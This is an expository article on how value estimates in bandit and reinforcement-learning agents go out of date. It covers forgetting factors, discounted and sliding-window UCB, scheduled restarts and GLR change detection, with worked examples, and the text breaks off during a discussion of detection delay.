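# Forgetting and change detection for outdated value estimates in bandits and reinforcement learning

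## How a learned estimate goes out of date

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that choose actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their later choices to earn more. Most of these agents store an estimate of how much reward each option will bring, and usually pick the option with the highest estimate. This works well while the rewards don't change. If an option becomes worthless, its estimate falls only as new results come in, and a long record of good rewards can keep it high well after the change. The two main remedies are forgetting, which gives old rewards less weight than new ones, and change detection, which uses a statistical test to signal when recent rewards no longer fit earlier ones, so that the agent can start afresh. Both can make estimates less accurate when nothing has changed, because they discount or discard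 old rewards that are still good evidence.

### Estimates and prediction errors

The simplest setting for the problem is the multi-armed bandit. In every round, a learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which the learner does not know. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, stress that the learner observes only the reward of the arm it selected. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a doctor choosing between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. The doctor sees how the chosen treatment worked for each patient, but not how the other treatments would have worked.

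The obvious estimate of an arm's worth is the average of the rewards it has paid so far. A learner can keep that average without storing the rewards. Write Q for the current estimate and r for the nth reward from the arm; the new average is then

Q ← Q + (1/n)(r − Q).

The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward was above or below the estimate. The fraction in front of it is the step size, or learning rate. For a sample average, the step size shrinks with each reward, so the second reward moves the estimate by half of the error and the hundredth by one hundredth of it. This is fine if the arm never changes.

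The standard alternative is to hold the step size at a constant α between 0 and 1:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Sutton and Barto show what this does to old data by substituting the rule into itself. The new estimate is αr plus (1 − α) times the old estimate, the old estimate was built in the same way from the reward before, and so on back to the initial guess Q₁:

Qₙ₊₁ = αrₙ + α(1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿQ₁.

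The weights add up to 1, and each is 1 − α times the next more recent one, where 1 − α is the forgetting factor. With α = 0.1, the latest reward has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and a reward from 22 pulls earlier has less than 0.01. A sample average gives every reward the weight 1/n, regardless of age. The exponentially weighted average predates reinforcement learning. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced it in 1959 for industrial quality control, to respond faster when the mean of a production process shifts.

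### One hundred good pulls, then nothing

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 on each of its first 100 pulls and 0 on every pull after that. The sample average is 1 after the hundredth pull and 100/(100 + m) after m more, so it takes 100 zero rewards to fall to 0.5 and 900 to fall to 0.1. A learner that starts from an estimate of 0 and uses a constant step size of 0.1 reaches 0.99997 by the hundredth pull. Each zero reward then multiplies its estimate by 0.9, so the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven zeros and below 0.1 after 22.

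The sample average also adapts more slowly the longer the good period lasted. If the arm had given a reward of 1 on each of the first 1,000 pulls, the sample average would need 1,000 zeros to fall to 0.5, while the constant-step estimate would still need seven.

The reward lost to this delay depends on the other arms available. If a second arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and the learner knows this and always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, a learner using a sample average pulls the first arm, which now gives no reward, 67 more times before its estimate drops below 0.6. With a constant step size of 0.1, the learner does so five times. Each of those pulls loses 0.6 compared with the second arm, so the total losses are 40.2 and 3.

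Bandit researchers measure this kind of loss as dynamic regret: the reward lost compared with choosing the currently best arm at every step. If μᵢ,ₜ is the mean reward of arm i in round t, and Aₜ is the arm the learner pulls, then the dynamic regret over T rounds is the expected value of

Σₜ (maxᵢ μᵢ,ₜ − μ with i = Aₜ).

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the arm that is best in each round. Static regret, an older measure, compares it with the single arm that would have been best over the whole run, so it can hide a learner's reliance on an outdated estimate. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 for 500 rounds and then 0, while arm B does the reverse. Either arm yields a total of 500 if pulled throughout, so a learner that pulls A for all 1,000 rounds has a static regret of zero but a dynamic regret of 500. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in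 a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

A sample average can also fail in the opposite direction, when a poor arm becomes good. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses the term "belief inertia" for the way old observations delay a change in the ranking of the arms. One of its examples is built for ε-greedy, a rule that pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until about the middle of the run and 1 afterwards. If random exploration has collected B zeros from the second arm before the change, that arm's average cannot reach 0.5 until it has given B ones, and until then only random exploration tries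 it. Raising ε collects the ones faster, but it also collects more zeros before the change and wastes more pulls throughout. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that in the worst case the dynamic regret over T rounds is at least T/8 for every choice of ε, so the average loss per round does not fade as the run gets longer. The example is deliberately bad, but it is hard to dismiss as exotic because it has only one change and no noise.

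With a constant step of 0.1, seven ones raise the second arm's estimate above 0.5, however many zeros came before. But the learner has to pull the arm to see those ones. With two arms and ε of 0.1, random exploration picks the second arm once every 20 rounds on average, so seven pulls take about 140 rounds. Forgetting speeds up learning only for arms the learner pulls, because without a pull there is no prediction error. Sutton and Barto therefore hold that a learner in a changing environment has to keep exploring even if rewards contain no noise. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules, the subject of the next section, encourage this exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate.

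### What a constant step costs

So far the rewards have had no noise, which makes a constant step size look better than it otherwise would. If an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this never changes, its sample average converges to 0.5. The constant-step estimate keeps fluctuating forever, because each new reward moves it by a tenth of the prediction error.

The size of the jumping follows from the update rule. Let σ² be the variance of a single reward, let successive rewards be independent, and let V be the variance of the estimate. The new estimate is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the reward, so its variance is (1 − α)²V + α²σ². In the long run the variance stops changing, and setting the new variance equal to the old one gives

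V = α²σ² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = ασ² / (2 − α).

With a constant step α = 0.1, the estimate's long-run variance is about 0.053σ², where σ² is the variance of the rewards. In the example σ is 0.5, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11 around the true mean of 0.5, and values near 0.4 or 0.6 are common. A sample average of n rewards has variance σ²/n, so in the long run an estimate with constant step α is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, or 19 rewards for α = 0.1. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for quality-control software, gives the same equivalence as α = 2/(w + 1), where w is the number of equally weighted observations.

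The lag after a change follows just as directly. If the mean jumps by an amount Δ, the expected gap between estimate and truth is (1 − α)ⁿΔ after n pulls. Smaller steps leave a calmer estimate and a slower one, as these figures show:

| Step size α | Zeros needed to bring an estimate of 1 below 0.5 | Long-run standard deviation of the estimate | Plain average with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
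| 0.3 | 2 | 0.42σ | about 6 rewards |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.23σ | 19 rewards |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.16σ | 39 rewards |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.07σ | 199 rewards |

The same problem occurs in other fields. *SALAD* (2025), a paper on choosing transmission settings for a radio link, describes how updates with a fixed step size approach their target at a rate proportional to the step size, then fluctuate around it, with larger steps causing wider fluctuations.

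The best step size α balances lag against noise. Suppose an arm's mean reward jumps by Δ and then holds for L pulls. Over those pulls, the squared lag sums to about Δ²/(α(2 − α)), and reward noise with standard deviation σ adds Lασ²/(2 − α). The total is smallest when α is close to Δ/(σ√L). If the jumps are as large as σ, the best step size is about 0.1 when the arm changes every 100 pulls and about 0.01 when it changes every 10,000. Using this formula requires knowing the noise, the size of the changes and their frequency, which are usually unknown in advance.

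Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, generalizes this tradeoff. For an average of independent rewards, his bound on the total squared error, excluding the initial error, has two parts. The noise part is ασ²T/(2 − α), the same expression as above summed over T rounds. The lag part is W/α², where W is the sum of the squared changes in the mean. He also proves that, for a certain range of W and Gaussian noise, a well-chosen constant step comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case error any estimator could achieve, even one that sees all the observations, including future ones, before making any estimates. So the tradeoff between lag and noise does not arise because the constant-step rule is crude. However, the guarantee assumes a new observation of the target in every round, and a bandit learner gets that only for the arm it pulls.

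In classical theory, a value estimate should converge, and the standard conditions for convergence with probability 1 are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares sum to a finite number. The sequence 1/n meets both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second. Sutton and Barto consider this desirable when rewards change, because the estimate keeps responding to new rewards. Continued tracking may help even when rewards do not change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* presents a small constructed problem with fixed rules on which a learner that keeps tracking does better than any learner that converges, and reports the same result for an application to computer Go.

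### Breakpoints and drift

Any claim about how well a method handles change depends on the kind of change its designers assumed. Bandit research mostly uses two models of change.

In one model of change, reward distributions stay fixed for a while and then switch abruptly. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, call the unknown moments of change breakpoints, and researchers call an environment that stays fixed between them piecewise-stationary. The paper's examples are a radio user looking for an empty channel when availability may change, and a news site whose visitors lose interest in one story and take up another. More breakpoints make the problem harder, since the estimates can be poor for some rounds after each one.

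The second model allows drift, in which rewards change gradually, possibly in every round. Counting breakpoints doesn't help here, because an arm whose mean slides from 1 to 0 in 100 equal steps has changed 100 times. Besbes and colleagues instead add up the largest change in any arm's mean in each round and require that the total over the run stay within a variation budget V. The slide from 1 to 0 uses up a budget of 1, and so does a single drop from 1 to 0, so the budget covers jumps as well as drift. Allowing such varied changes makes the problem harder. For a fixed number of arms and a fixed budget, they prove that no learner can guarantee a dynamic regret that grows more slowly than T to the power 2/3, compared with the square root of T when rewards never change. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

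With a constant step size α, the estimate's lag after a jump starts large and dies away. Under steady drift of δ per pull, the lag settles at δ/α, because each pull moves the mean by δ while the update closes a fraction α of the gap. In the 100-step slide δ is 0.01, so a step size of 0.1 leaves the estimate trailing by about 0.1. A sample average that began with the slide would trail by about half of the total movement so far, so its lag would keep growing. Khodadadian's W sums squared changes, so the single drop contributes 1 and the slide only 0.01.

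An experimenter can test abrupt and gradual changes in reward on the same data. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which presents a bandit system for tuning communication software, uses a test environment that swaps the rewards at step 50 in one condition and blends the old rewards into the new ones between steps 35 and 65 in another.

### When actions lead to other actions

In a standard bandit, a choice doesn't affect which rewards are available later. In most other tasks it does, so reward has to be distinguished from value. Reward is what the agent receives at a step. Value is the total reward it can expect from a state onward, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less according to a discount factor γ. Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values are predictions of reward. The environment gives the agent rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate the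 values it uses to choose actions, and keep re-estimating them over its whole lifetime.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the best-known way to estimate them. When the agent moves from state S to state S′ and receives reward r, it updates the stored value of S by

V(S) ← V(S) + α[r + γV(S′) − V(S)].

Temporal-difference (TD) learning also uses the constant-step rule, but its target is the reward plus the stored value of the next state, so each estimate depends partly on another. Sutton and Barto compare it with Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the end of an episode and uses the total reward that followed. On a five-state random walk, the TD estimates were consistently more accurate, but they kept fluctuating after 100 episodes, as expected from the variance formula.

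An agent that learns from its own stored estimates can adapt slowly when rewards change. Consider a single state that leads back to itself and pays a reward each time, with a discount factor of 0.9. The target for each update is the reward plus 0.9 times the agent's old estimate. If the reward stops, an update with a step size of 0.1 closes only 1% of the gap, so the value takes 69 updates to fall by half. A running average of the reward with the same step size takes seven. Values can also go out of date when the environment stays the same, because a state's value depends on the agent's later actions, and the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

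TD learning also assigns value to things that produce no reward themselves. Sutton and Barto describe a man preparing breakfast who picks up a spoon to eat his cereal, which he wants for nourishment. The spoon has instrumental value because he values it for what it leads to, whereas something valued as an end in itself has terminal value. In reinforcement learning the reward signal defines the goal, so anything that earns no reward directly can have only instrumental value.

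An agent can pick up a key, carry it to a locked chest and open the chest for a reward of 1. Picking up the key gives no reward, so its value comes entirely from the chest. With a discount factor of 0.9, and after enough trips, the agent stores a value of 1 for standing at the chest with the key and 0.9 for holding the key. Someone then empties the chest. On the next trip, the agent picks up the key and walks to the chest. The update for holding the key compares 0.9 with the chest's discounted value, which is also 0.9, so the prediction error is zero. The agent then opens the chest and finds nothing, which lowers only the chest's estimate, from 1 to 0.9 at a step size of 0.1. The key is now worthless, but its stored value is still 0.9. A Monte Carlo learner would have lowered it to 0.81 on the same trip because it updates from the total reward received.

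On the next trip the key's value starts to fall, but only as fast as the chest's lowered estimate allows. A later section shows how long that takes. An agent that stops making the trip gets no more prediction errors, so its value for the key stays high indefinitely.

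## Discounted and sliding-window UCB when the best option switches

A learner gets no new evidence about an arm it has stopped pulling, so a rule for changing rewards has to control how often the learner goes back to such arms as well as how fast it forgets. Upper-confidence-bound rules do both with a single number for each arm, its index, which is the estimated mean plus the bonus for uncertainty. In every round the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. UCB1, the standard rule for fixed rewards between 0 and 1, gives arm i in round t the index

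x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward from the arm so far and nᵢ is the number of times the learner has pulled it. Every pull shrinks the arm's bonus. The bonus of a neglected arm creeps up with ln t, so the learner never drops an arm for good.

UCB works very well when the reward distributions are fixed. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) gives the usual guarantee that expected regret after T rounds is at most the sum of 8 ln T/Δᵢ over the worse arms, plus a constant, where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's mean and the best arm's mean. With one worse arm and a gap of 0.5, this bound is about 150 for 10,000 rounds and about 220 for a million.

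The regret stays low because the learner rarely pulls the worse arm. If we ignore the better arm's small bonus, the learner returns to the worse arm only when that arm's bonus, √(2 ln t / n), exceeds 0.5, or n < 8 ln t, where n is the number of times it has been pulled. Each further pull therefore needs ln t to rise by 1/8, so t has to grow by about 13%. The learner tries the worse arm about once every 1,300 rounds around round 10,000, and about once every 13,000 around round 100,000. If that arm becomes the best one between pulls, the learner gets no evidence of the change until it pulls the arm again.

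### Why a logarithmic rule must miss changes

Garivier and Moulines prove that every rule with such low regret has this weakness. They start with a game in which nothing changes and one arm is always bad. They then divide the run into equal periods, pick one at random, and make the bad arm the best during that period only. The learner can detect the change only by pulling that arm during the period.

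If the learner pulls the bad arm about N times over the whole run, and there are roughly N periods, then a typical period contains about one pull. One pull seldom carries enough information to tell the new rewards from the old, so the learner goes on as before and loses the difference for most of the period, which is about T/N rounds long. In the exact version, if R is the rule's regret in the unchanging game, its expected regret in the altered game is at least

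C · T / R,

where C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. For UCB1, R grows like log T, so the regret after the change is of order T/log T. That is barely better than losing a fixed amount in every round.

The same inequality implies that the product of any rule's regrets in the two games is at least C · T, so the larger of the two is at least √(CT). A rule that does well after breakpoints must therefore have higher regret when there are none.

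### Two ways to forget

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB, or D-UCB, in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines supplied the analysis. It replaces UCB1's counts and averages with weighted ones. Let ρ be the forgetting factor and Xₛ the reward in round s, and let the sums run over the rounds in which the learner pulled arm i:

Nᵢ = Σₛ ρ^(t−s)

x̄ᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σₛ ρ^(t−s) Xₛ

bonusᵢ = 2B √(ξ ln(N₁ + … + N_K) / Nᵢ).

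B is an upper bound on the rewards, K is the number of arms, and ξ is a constant that sets how much the learner explores. The proofs require ξ > 1/2. The total weight N₁ + … + N_K approaches 1/(1 − ρ), which is roughly the rule's memory in rounds.

D-UCB discounts past rewards in every round, for every arm, whereas the constant-step average of the previous section does so only when the learner pulls the arm. When the learner leaves an arm alone, the weighted sum of its rewards and its weighted count shrink at the same rate, so the average does not change, but the smaller count makes the bonus larger. With ρ = 0.995, the count of a neglected arm halves in 138 rounds, which raises its bonus by about 41%. Keeping the estimate but treating it as less certain seems the right response to an arm that may have changed.

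Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, build the same idea into Thompson sampling, a rule that keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Their version discounts the success and failure counts of all arms in every round, so an unplayed arm keeps its mean while its distribution widens. They argue that an earlier method, which discounts only the arm just played, suits rewards that change only with use. It can fail when a formerly poor arm improves while the old favourite stays the same, because the favourite's statistics give the learner no reason to try other arms.

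Garivier and Moulines's own rule, sliding-window UCB or SW-UCB, forgets more abruptly. It computes the average and the count Nᵢ from the last τ rounds only, all with equal weight, and uses the bonus

B √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / Nᵢ).

In SW-UCB, rewards from before a breakpoint stop affecting the indices once τ rounds have passed. In D-UCB, old rewards always keep a small weight, so its bonus has an extra factor of 2. In the proof, half of the bonus covers noise and the other half covers the error those rewards still cause. SW-UCB must store its last τ choices and rewards, while D-UCB needs only two running numbers per arm.

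Both rules keep exploring at a steady rate. Suppose two arms have means 0.5 apart, every reward equals its arm's mean, B = 1 and ξ = 1/2. D-UCB with ρ = 0.995 settles where the two indices are equal, which is when the worse arm has about 19 of the total weight of 200. The learner therefore spends nearly 10% of its rounds on the worse arm for as long as it runs. SW-UCB with a window of 300 rounds keeps about eight pulls of the worse arm in the window, or a little under 3%, whereas under UCB1 the share falls towards zero.

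### Choosing the memory

Garivier and Moulines bound how often SW-UCB pulls an arm while some other arm is better. Over T rounds with Υ breakpoints, the expected number of such pulls is at most

C(τ) · T ln τ / τ + τΥ + (ln τ)².

A longer window τ reduces one of the two large terms and increases the other. The term T ln τ/τ is the regret from forgetting, because the learner must repeat on the order of ln τ trial pulls in each of the T/τ stretches of τ rounds. The term τΥ is the regret from outdated rewards, which stay in the window for up to τ rounds after each of the Υ breakpoints and may lead the learner to pull the wrong arm every time. Setting τ = 2B√(T ln T / Υ) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order √(ΥT ln T).

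For D-UCB the corresponding choice is

ρ = 1 − (1/4B)√(Υ/T),

and the regret is of order √(ΥT) · ln T. For a fixed number of breakpoints, both rules therefore come within logarithmic factors of the √T floor.

With T = 10,000 and B = 1, four breakpoints give a forgetting factor of 0.995, which gives a memory of about 200 rounds, and a window of about 300 rounds. A hundred breakpoints give a forgetting factor of 0.975, a memory of about 40 rounds, and a window of about 60. The designer has to supply both T and the number of breakpoints Υ before the run begins. Garivier and Moulines handle an unknown T by resetting the parameter each time the run doubles in length, but this still requires knowing how fast the number of breakpoints grows. If breakpoints keep arriving at a constant rate, no setting makes their bound grow more slowly than T.

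A wrong guess for the number of breakpoints Υ raises the regret bound only moderately. Without the logarithms, the bound has the form a/τ + Υτ, and a window c times too long or too short multiplies it by (c + 1/c)/2. The best window is proportional to 1/√Υ, so someone who expects four breakpoints and gets 100 has a window five times too long, and the bound is 2.6 times what the right window would give. Someone who expects 100 and gets four has a window five times too short, which also multiplies the bound by 2.6, although the bound is smaller to begin with because there are fewer breakpoints.

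These are ratios of worst-case guarantees, and the two mistakes have quite different effects in practice. Suppose there is a breakpoint every 100 rounds, 100 in total, and the forgetting factor is 0.995. Even if the learner pulls an arm in every round, 61% of the weight in the arm's estimate is still on rewards from before the last breakpoint when the next one arrives, so the estimate is always based mostly on outdated rewards. With 0.975 the figure is 8%. The opposite mistake is to use 0.975 when there are only four breakpoints. The estimates are then current but noisy, and in the two-arm example with a gap of 0.5 the learner spends about 19% of its rounds on the worse arm, twice as many as with 0.995.

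### Simulations and a use inside a deep agent

Garivier and Moulines compared the rules with UCB1 and EXP3.S on two small problems. EXP3.S is a randomized method for rewards that an adversary might choose. It becomes more likely to choose an arm after that arm gives good rewards, but it keeps every arm's weight high enough for the arm to recover.

Their first problem has three arms and 10,000 rounds, and every reward is 0 or 1. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3 throughout. Arm 3 does so with probability 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability is 0.9. D-UCB and SW-UCB performed almost equally well, and both found the new best arm after a change in the probabilities with much less waste than EXP3.S and UCB1.

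UCB1 reacted very fast to the first breakpoint, at round 3,000, because it had rarely pulled arm 3 and the arm's bonus was still large. After the second breakpoint, at round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to arm 1. If an arm has 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes another 8,000 averaging 0.4 to bring the mean down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left. Each pull of arm 3 in that phase lost only 0.1 in expected reward. A larger drop in arm 3's reward would have increased the loss per pull, but UCB1 would also have switched back sooner.

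In the second problem, reward probabilities drift instead of changing at breakpoints, a case the theorems do not cover. One arm always gives a reward with probability 0.5, while the other's probability cycles smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. D-UCB and SW-UCB tracked these cycles, EXP3.S did so less well, and UCB1 failed to identify the current best arm.

The experiment on the first problem uses a forgetting factor of 0.9975 and a window of about 1,200 rounds, both tuned to the known run length and number of breakpoints. The paper's own formulas would have given about 0.9965 and 430. The experiments therefore show what the rules can do with a good setting, but finding one is the hard part in most applications.

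Wei and Srivastava ran a broader comparison with three arms and 500 runs per method. In one environment the arms' success probabilities drifted randomly, and in the other they followed sine waves. D-UCB and two other forgetting rules based on UCB had lower regret than the methods derived from EXP3. Discounted Thompson sampling did best while the best arm stayed the same, but it incurred more regret at each switch and finished with higher regret than two of the UCB-based rules.

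The best-known use of sliding-window UCB is probably in Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020 as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. Agent57 learned a family of policies that had different discount factors and ranged from very exploratory to mostly exploitative. A sliding-window bandit chose which policy to play for each episode, treating each policy as an arm and the episode's score as its reward. A policy's usefulness changed during training, partly because the policy was still learning, so an average over all of training would have been badly out of date.

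### Restarting on a schedule

For rewards that drift within a variation budget V, the full lower bound of Besbes and colleagues is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). To prove it, they divide the run into batches. In each batch, one arm drawn at random has a mean slightly above 1/2, and the others have a mean of exactly 1/2. The margin is so small that the learner cannot reliably find the good arm before the batch ends, and what it learned in one batch does not help in the next.

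With two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1, the construction uses about 80 batches of 12,600 rounds and a margin of about 0.013, so the changes between batches add up to roughly the whole budget. A single breakpoint could also use the whole budget, but many switches do more harm because each one is too small to detect in time.

Periodically restarting an algorithm built for adversarial conditions is a simple way to come close to this limit. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) describes the general method, and Besbes and colleagues apply it to EXP3. Their algorithm, Rexp3, has regret that matches the lower bound up to a factor logarithmic in the number of arms.

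Wei and Srivastava show the same thing for a relative of UCB1, which makes the trade-off easy to follow. They start from MOSS, a rule whose bonus falls to zero once an arm has had its equal share of the pulls, T/K. When rewards are fixed, its regret over T rounds is at most 49√(KT). Suppose the learner restarts MOSS every τ rounds. Starting over costs up to 49√(Kτ) each time, and it happens T/τ times. Within an interval the means can move by some amount v, and a learner that relies on slightly old rewards loses at most about 3v per round because of it. Over the whole run, those losses add up to at most 3τV. The two costs balance when

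τ = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3),

and then the total regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), the same as the lower bound. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, a budget of 1 calls for a restart every 585 rounds, and a budget of 8 for one every 147.

A restart discards useful rewards along with outdated ones, so regret rises steeply just after each restart. Wei and Srivastava also analyse a sliding-window version of MOSS with the same τ, which avoids these jumps and has regret of the same order. They retune D-UCB by setting its memory to the same length, but its bound has an extra factor of ln T, which they attribute to D-UCB never dropping old rewards entirely.

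All of these schedules require knowing V. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) also analyses restarts at a fixed period, for a learner that knows the budgets in advance and can set the period accordingly, and finds a similar balance between the regret from restarting and the regret from drift. Wei and Srivastava suggest that methods that detect and react to changes may do better in experiments; the next section covers these methods.

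### One breakpoint is enough

Mendelson and Tadmor show that, in one important sense, a well-tuned window is not close to optimal for piecewise-stationary rewards, although the bounds so far make it look that way. Their argument extends the idea of belief inertia, which slows ε-greedy after a change, and is easiest to see in UCB without forgetting.

Suppose a learner has two arms, 10,000 rounds and a bonus of √(2 ln T / n). Both arms give zero reward for the first 1,250 rounds, so the learner alternates between them and pulls each one 625 times, which leaves both with a bonus of 0.172. Then arm 1 starts to give a reward of 1 and arm 2 a reward of 0.172. The indices are tied, so the learner has an even chance of pulling arm 2 first. If it does, arm 2's average rises by more than its bonus falls. Arm 2 now has the higher index, so the learner pulls it again, and the same thing happens.

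This never stops. Let c = 625 be the number of earlier pulls and x the number of pulls since the change, and write u = √(c/(c + x)), which is below 1. The average of arm 2 is then 0.172(1 − u²) and its bonus is 0.172u, so its index is

0.172 (1 + u − u²).

Because u is greater than u², this is always more than 0.172, the index of arm 1. The learner therefore pulls arm 2 for the remaining 8,750 rounds and never tries the arm with reward 1, losing 0.828 per round, or about 7,250 overall. Letting the bonus grow with ln t does not help. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that in the worst case with a single breakpoint, UCB's regret exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/K)T for long enough runs.

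A sliding window does end the lock, because the old zeros eventually drop out of it. Yet Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window length τ between K and T, some problem with at most one breakpoint gives SW-UCB a regret of at least

(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.

The proof uses two problems, and which one does the damage depends on the window.

A short window can do harm even on a problem with no breakpoint. In the harmful problem, one arm always gives a small reward Δ, of order √(K ln τ / τ), and the others always give zero. Because the rule keeps discarding old observations, the bonuses of the other arms keep recovering. Whenever the learner pulls the best arm, at least 15% of the rounds in its window must have gone to the others. Otherwise one of them would have so few pulls in the window that its bonus would exceed the best arm's whole index. A counting argument then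 shows that wrong pulls make up at least 3/23 of the rounds after the first τ. The resulting loss is of order T√(K ln τ / τ), which falls as the window gets longer.

A long window does badly on a version of the lock. All arms give zero reward for a short opening phase, just long enough for the learner to pull each one about 2.75 ln τ times. Then one arm starts to give 1 and the rest about 0.85. The learner is likely to try one of the others first, and it keeps pulling that arm until the opening zeros begin to leave the window, about τ rounds from the start. The loss is therefore proportional to τ.

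The figures below give their two bounds for two arms and a million rounds. The second row is the window that Garivier and Moulines's formula gives for one breakpoint.

| Window τ | Gap in the problem without a breakpoint | Least regret there | Least regret in the problem with one breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.176 | 22,900 | 70 |
| 7,434 | 0.073 | 9,500 | 570 |
| 50,000 | 0.031 | 3,900 | 3,800 |
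| 200,000 | 0.017 | 1,700 | 15,300 |

For any fixed window, the worst case is whichever of the two problems causes the larger loss. A longer window reduces one loss and increases the other. The best compromise is a window of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, which gives regret of the same order.

Garivier and Moulines's regret bound of order √(T ln T) for a fixed number of breakpoints is consistent with Mendelson and Tadmor's result because the two analyses treat the gap between arms differently. Garivier and Moulines fix the gap and then let T grow. Their constant C(τ) contains 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and the arm in question. Mendelson and Tadmor fix T and the window first and then choose the gap. The regret from relearning is the number of wrong pulls times the gap, roughly T ln τ / (τΔ). For a fixed Δ and a window near √T, it grows like √T. With Δ set to √(ln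 τ / τ), it becomes T√(ln τ / τ), which for the same window grows like T^(3/4). The √T guarantee is therefore the relevant one for long runs in which the arms differ by at least, say, 0.1, but if the arms may be arbitrarily close, T^(2/3) is the best a window can guarantee.

Mendelson and Tadmor blame the sliding window itself, because other methods do better on the same set of problems. EXP3.S has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) whenever there is at most one breakpoint, however close the arms are. But this comparison of growth rates is a poor guide to runs of ordinary length. For two arms and a million rounds, the lower bound on regret that holds for every window is about 1,500, while the constants Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S guarantee only that its regret is at most about 15,000. In their own simulations, SW-UCB beat a tuned EXP3.S. The theorem also fixes the multiplier inside the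 bonus at 2, four times the value in those simulations, and a smaller bonus would reduce the regret caused by forgetting in the problem without a breakpoint.

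## Detecting a change and restarting the learner

A learner with a change detector restarts only when recent rewards no longer fit earlier ones, whereas periodic restarts happen whether or not anything has changed. Until it restarts, the learner gives every reward equal weight, so its estimates keep getting more accurate. With a fixed window or forgetting factor, they would not. The method works best when the detector signals quickly after a real change and rarely signals without one.

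### A test on one stream of rewards

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test compares how well an arm's n rewards are described by one average and by two, one for the first k rewards and one for the rest. One average should be enough if the arm hasn't changed, but two fit better if it changed after the kth reward. The change could have come at any point, so the test tries every k from 1 to n − 1.

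For rewards of 0 or 1, let a be the average of the first k rewards, b the average of the others and c the average of all n. The score for a split at k is

GLR(k) = k · kl(a, c) + (n − k) · kl(b, c),

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when x equals y and grows as a success probability of y becomes a worse account of rewards that average x. The detector signals a change if any split scores above a threshold. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use the threshold ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ is the probability of a false signal that the designer will accept. In their experiments δ is 1/√T, or about 0.0045 for a run of T = 50,000 rounds.

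Suppose an arm gives 40 ones in its first 50 rewards, and then its success probability drops, so that the next 25 rewards contain only five ones. For a split at 50, the average is 0.8 before the split, 0.2 after it and 0.6 overall. The first 50 rewards contribute 50 × 0.0915 = 4.58 to the score and the last 25 contribute 25 × 0.335 = 8.37, for a total of 12.95. The threshold for 75 rewards is 11.89, so the detector signals a change. A split in the wrong place scores much less. For example, a split at 25 gives averages of 0.8 before and 0.5 after, and a score of only 3.3. Five rewards earlier, when there were four ones among the 20 rewards since the change, the split at 50 scored 11.15, which was below the threshold of 11.78.

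A long record of good rewards makes a sample average slower to respond to a change, but it makes the GLR test faster or at least no slower. The test signals at the third zero after either 100 or 1,000 ones in a row.

The test's main practical drawback is computation, because it has to score every split again after each new reward. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler test instead for this reason.

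### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm, which is a signal when nothing has changed, makes the learner discard good data and explore again. Detection delay is the time between a change and the signal, during which the learner may keep using outdated estimates. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The theorem of Gerogiannis and colleagues requires δ below 1/T, which in the example raises the threshold to at least 17.3. The detector would then need about 45 rewards after the change instead of about 25.

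The delay also depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. If rewards have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the mean shifts by Δ after k rewards, the expected averages give a score m rewards later of

(km / (k + m)) · Δ² / (2σ²).

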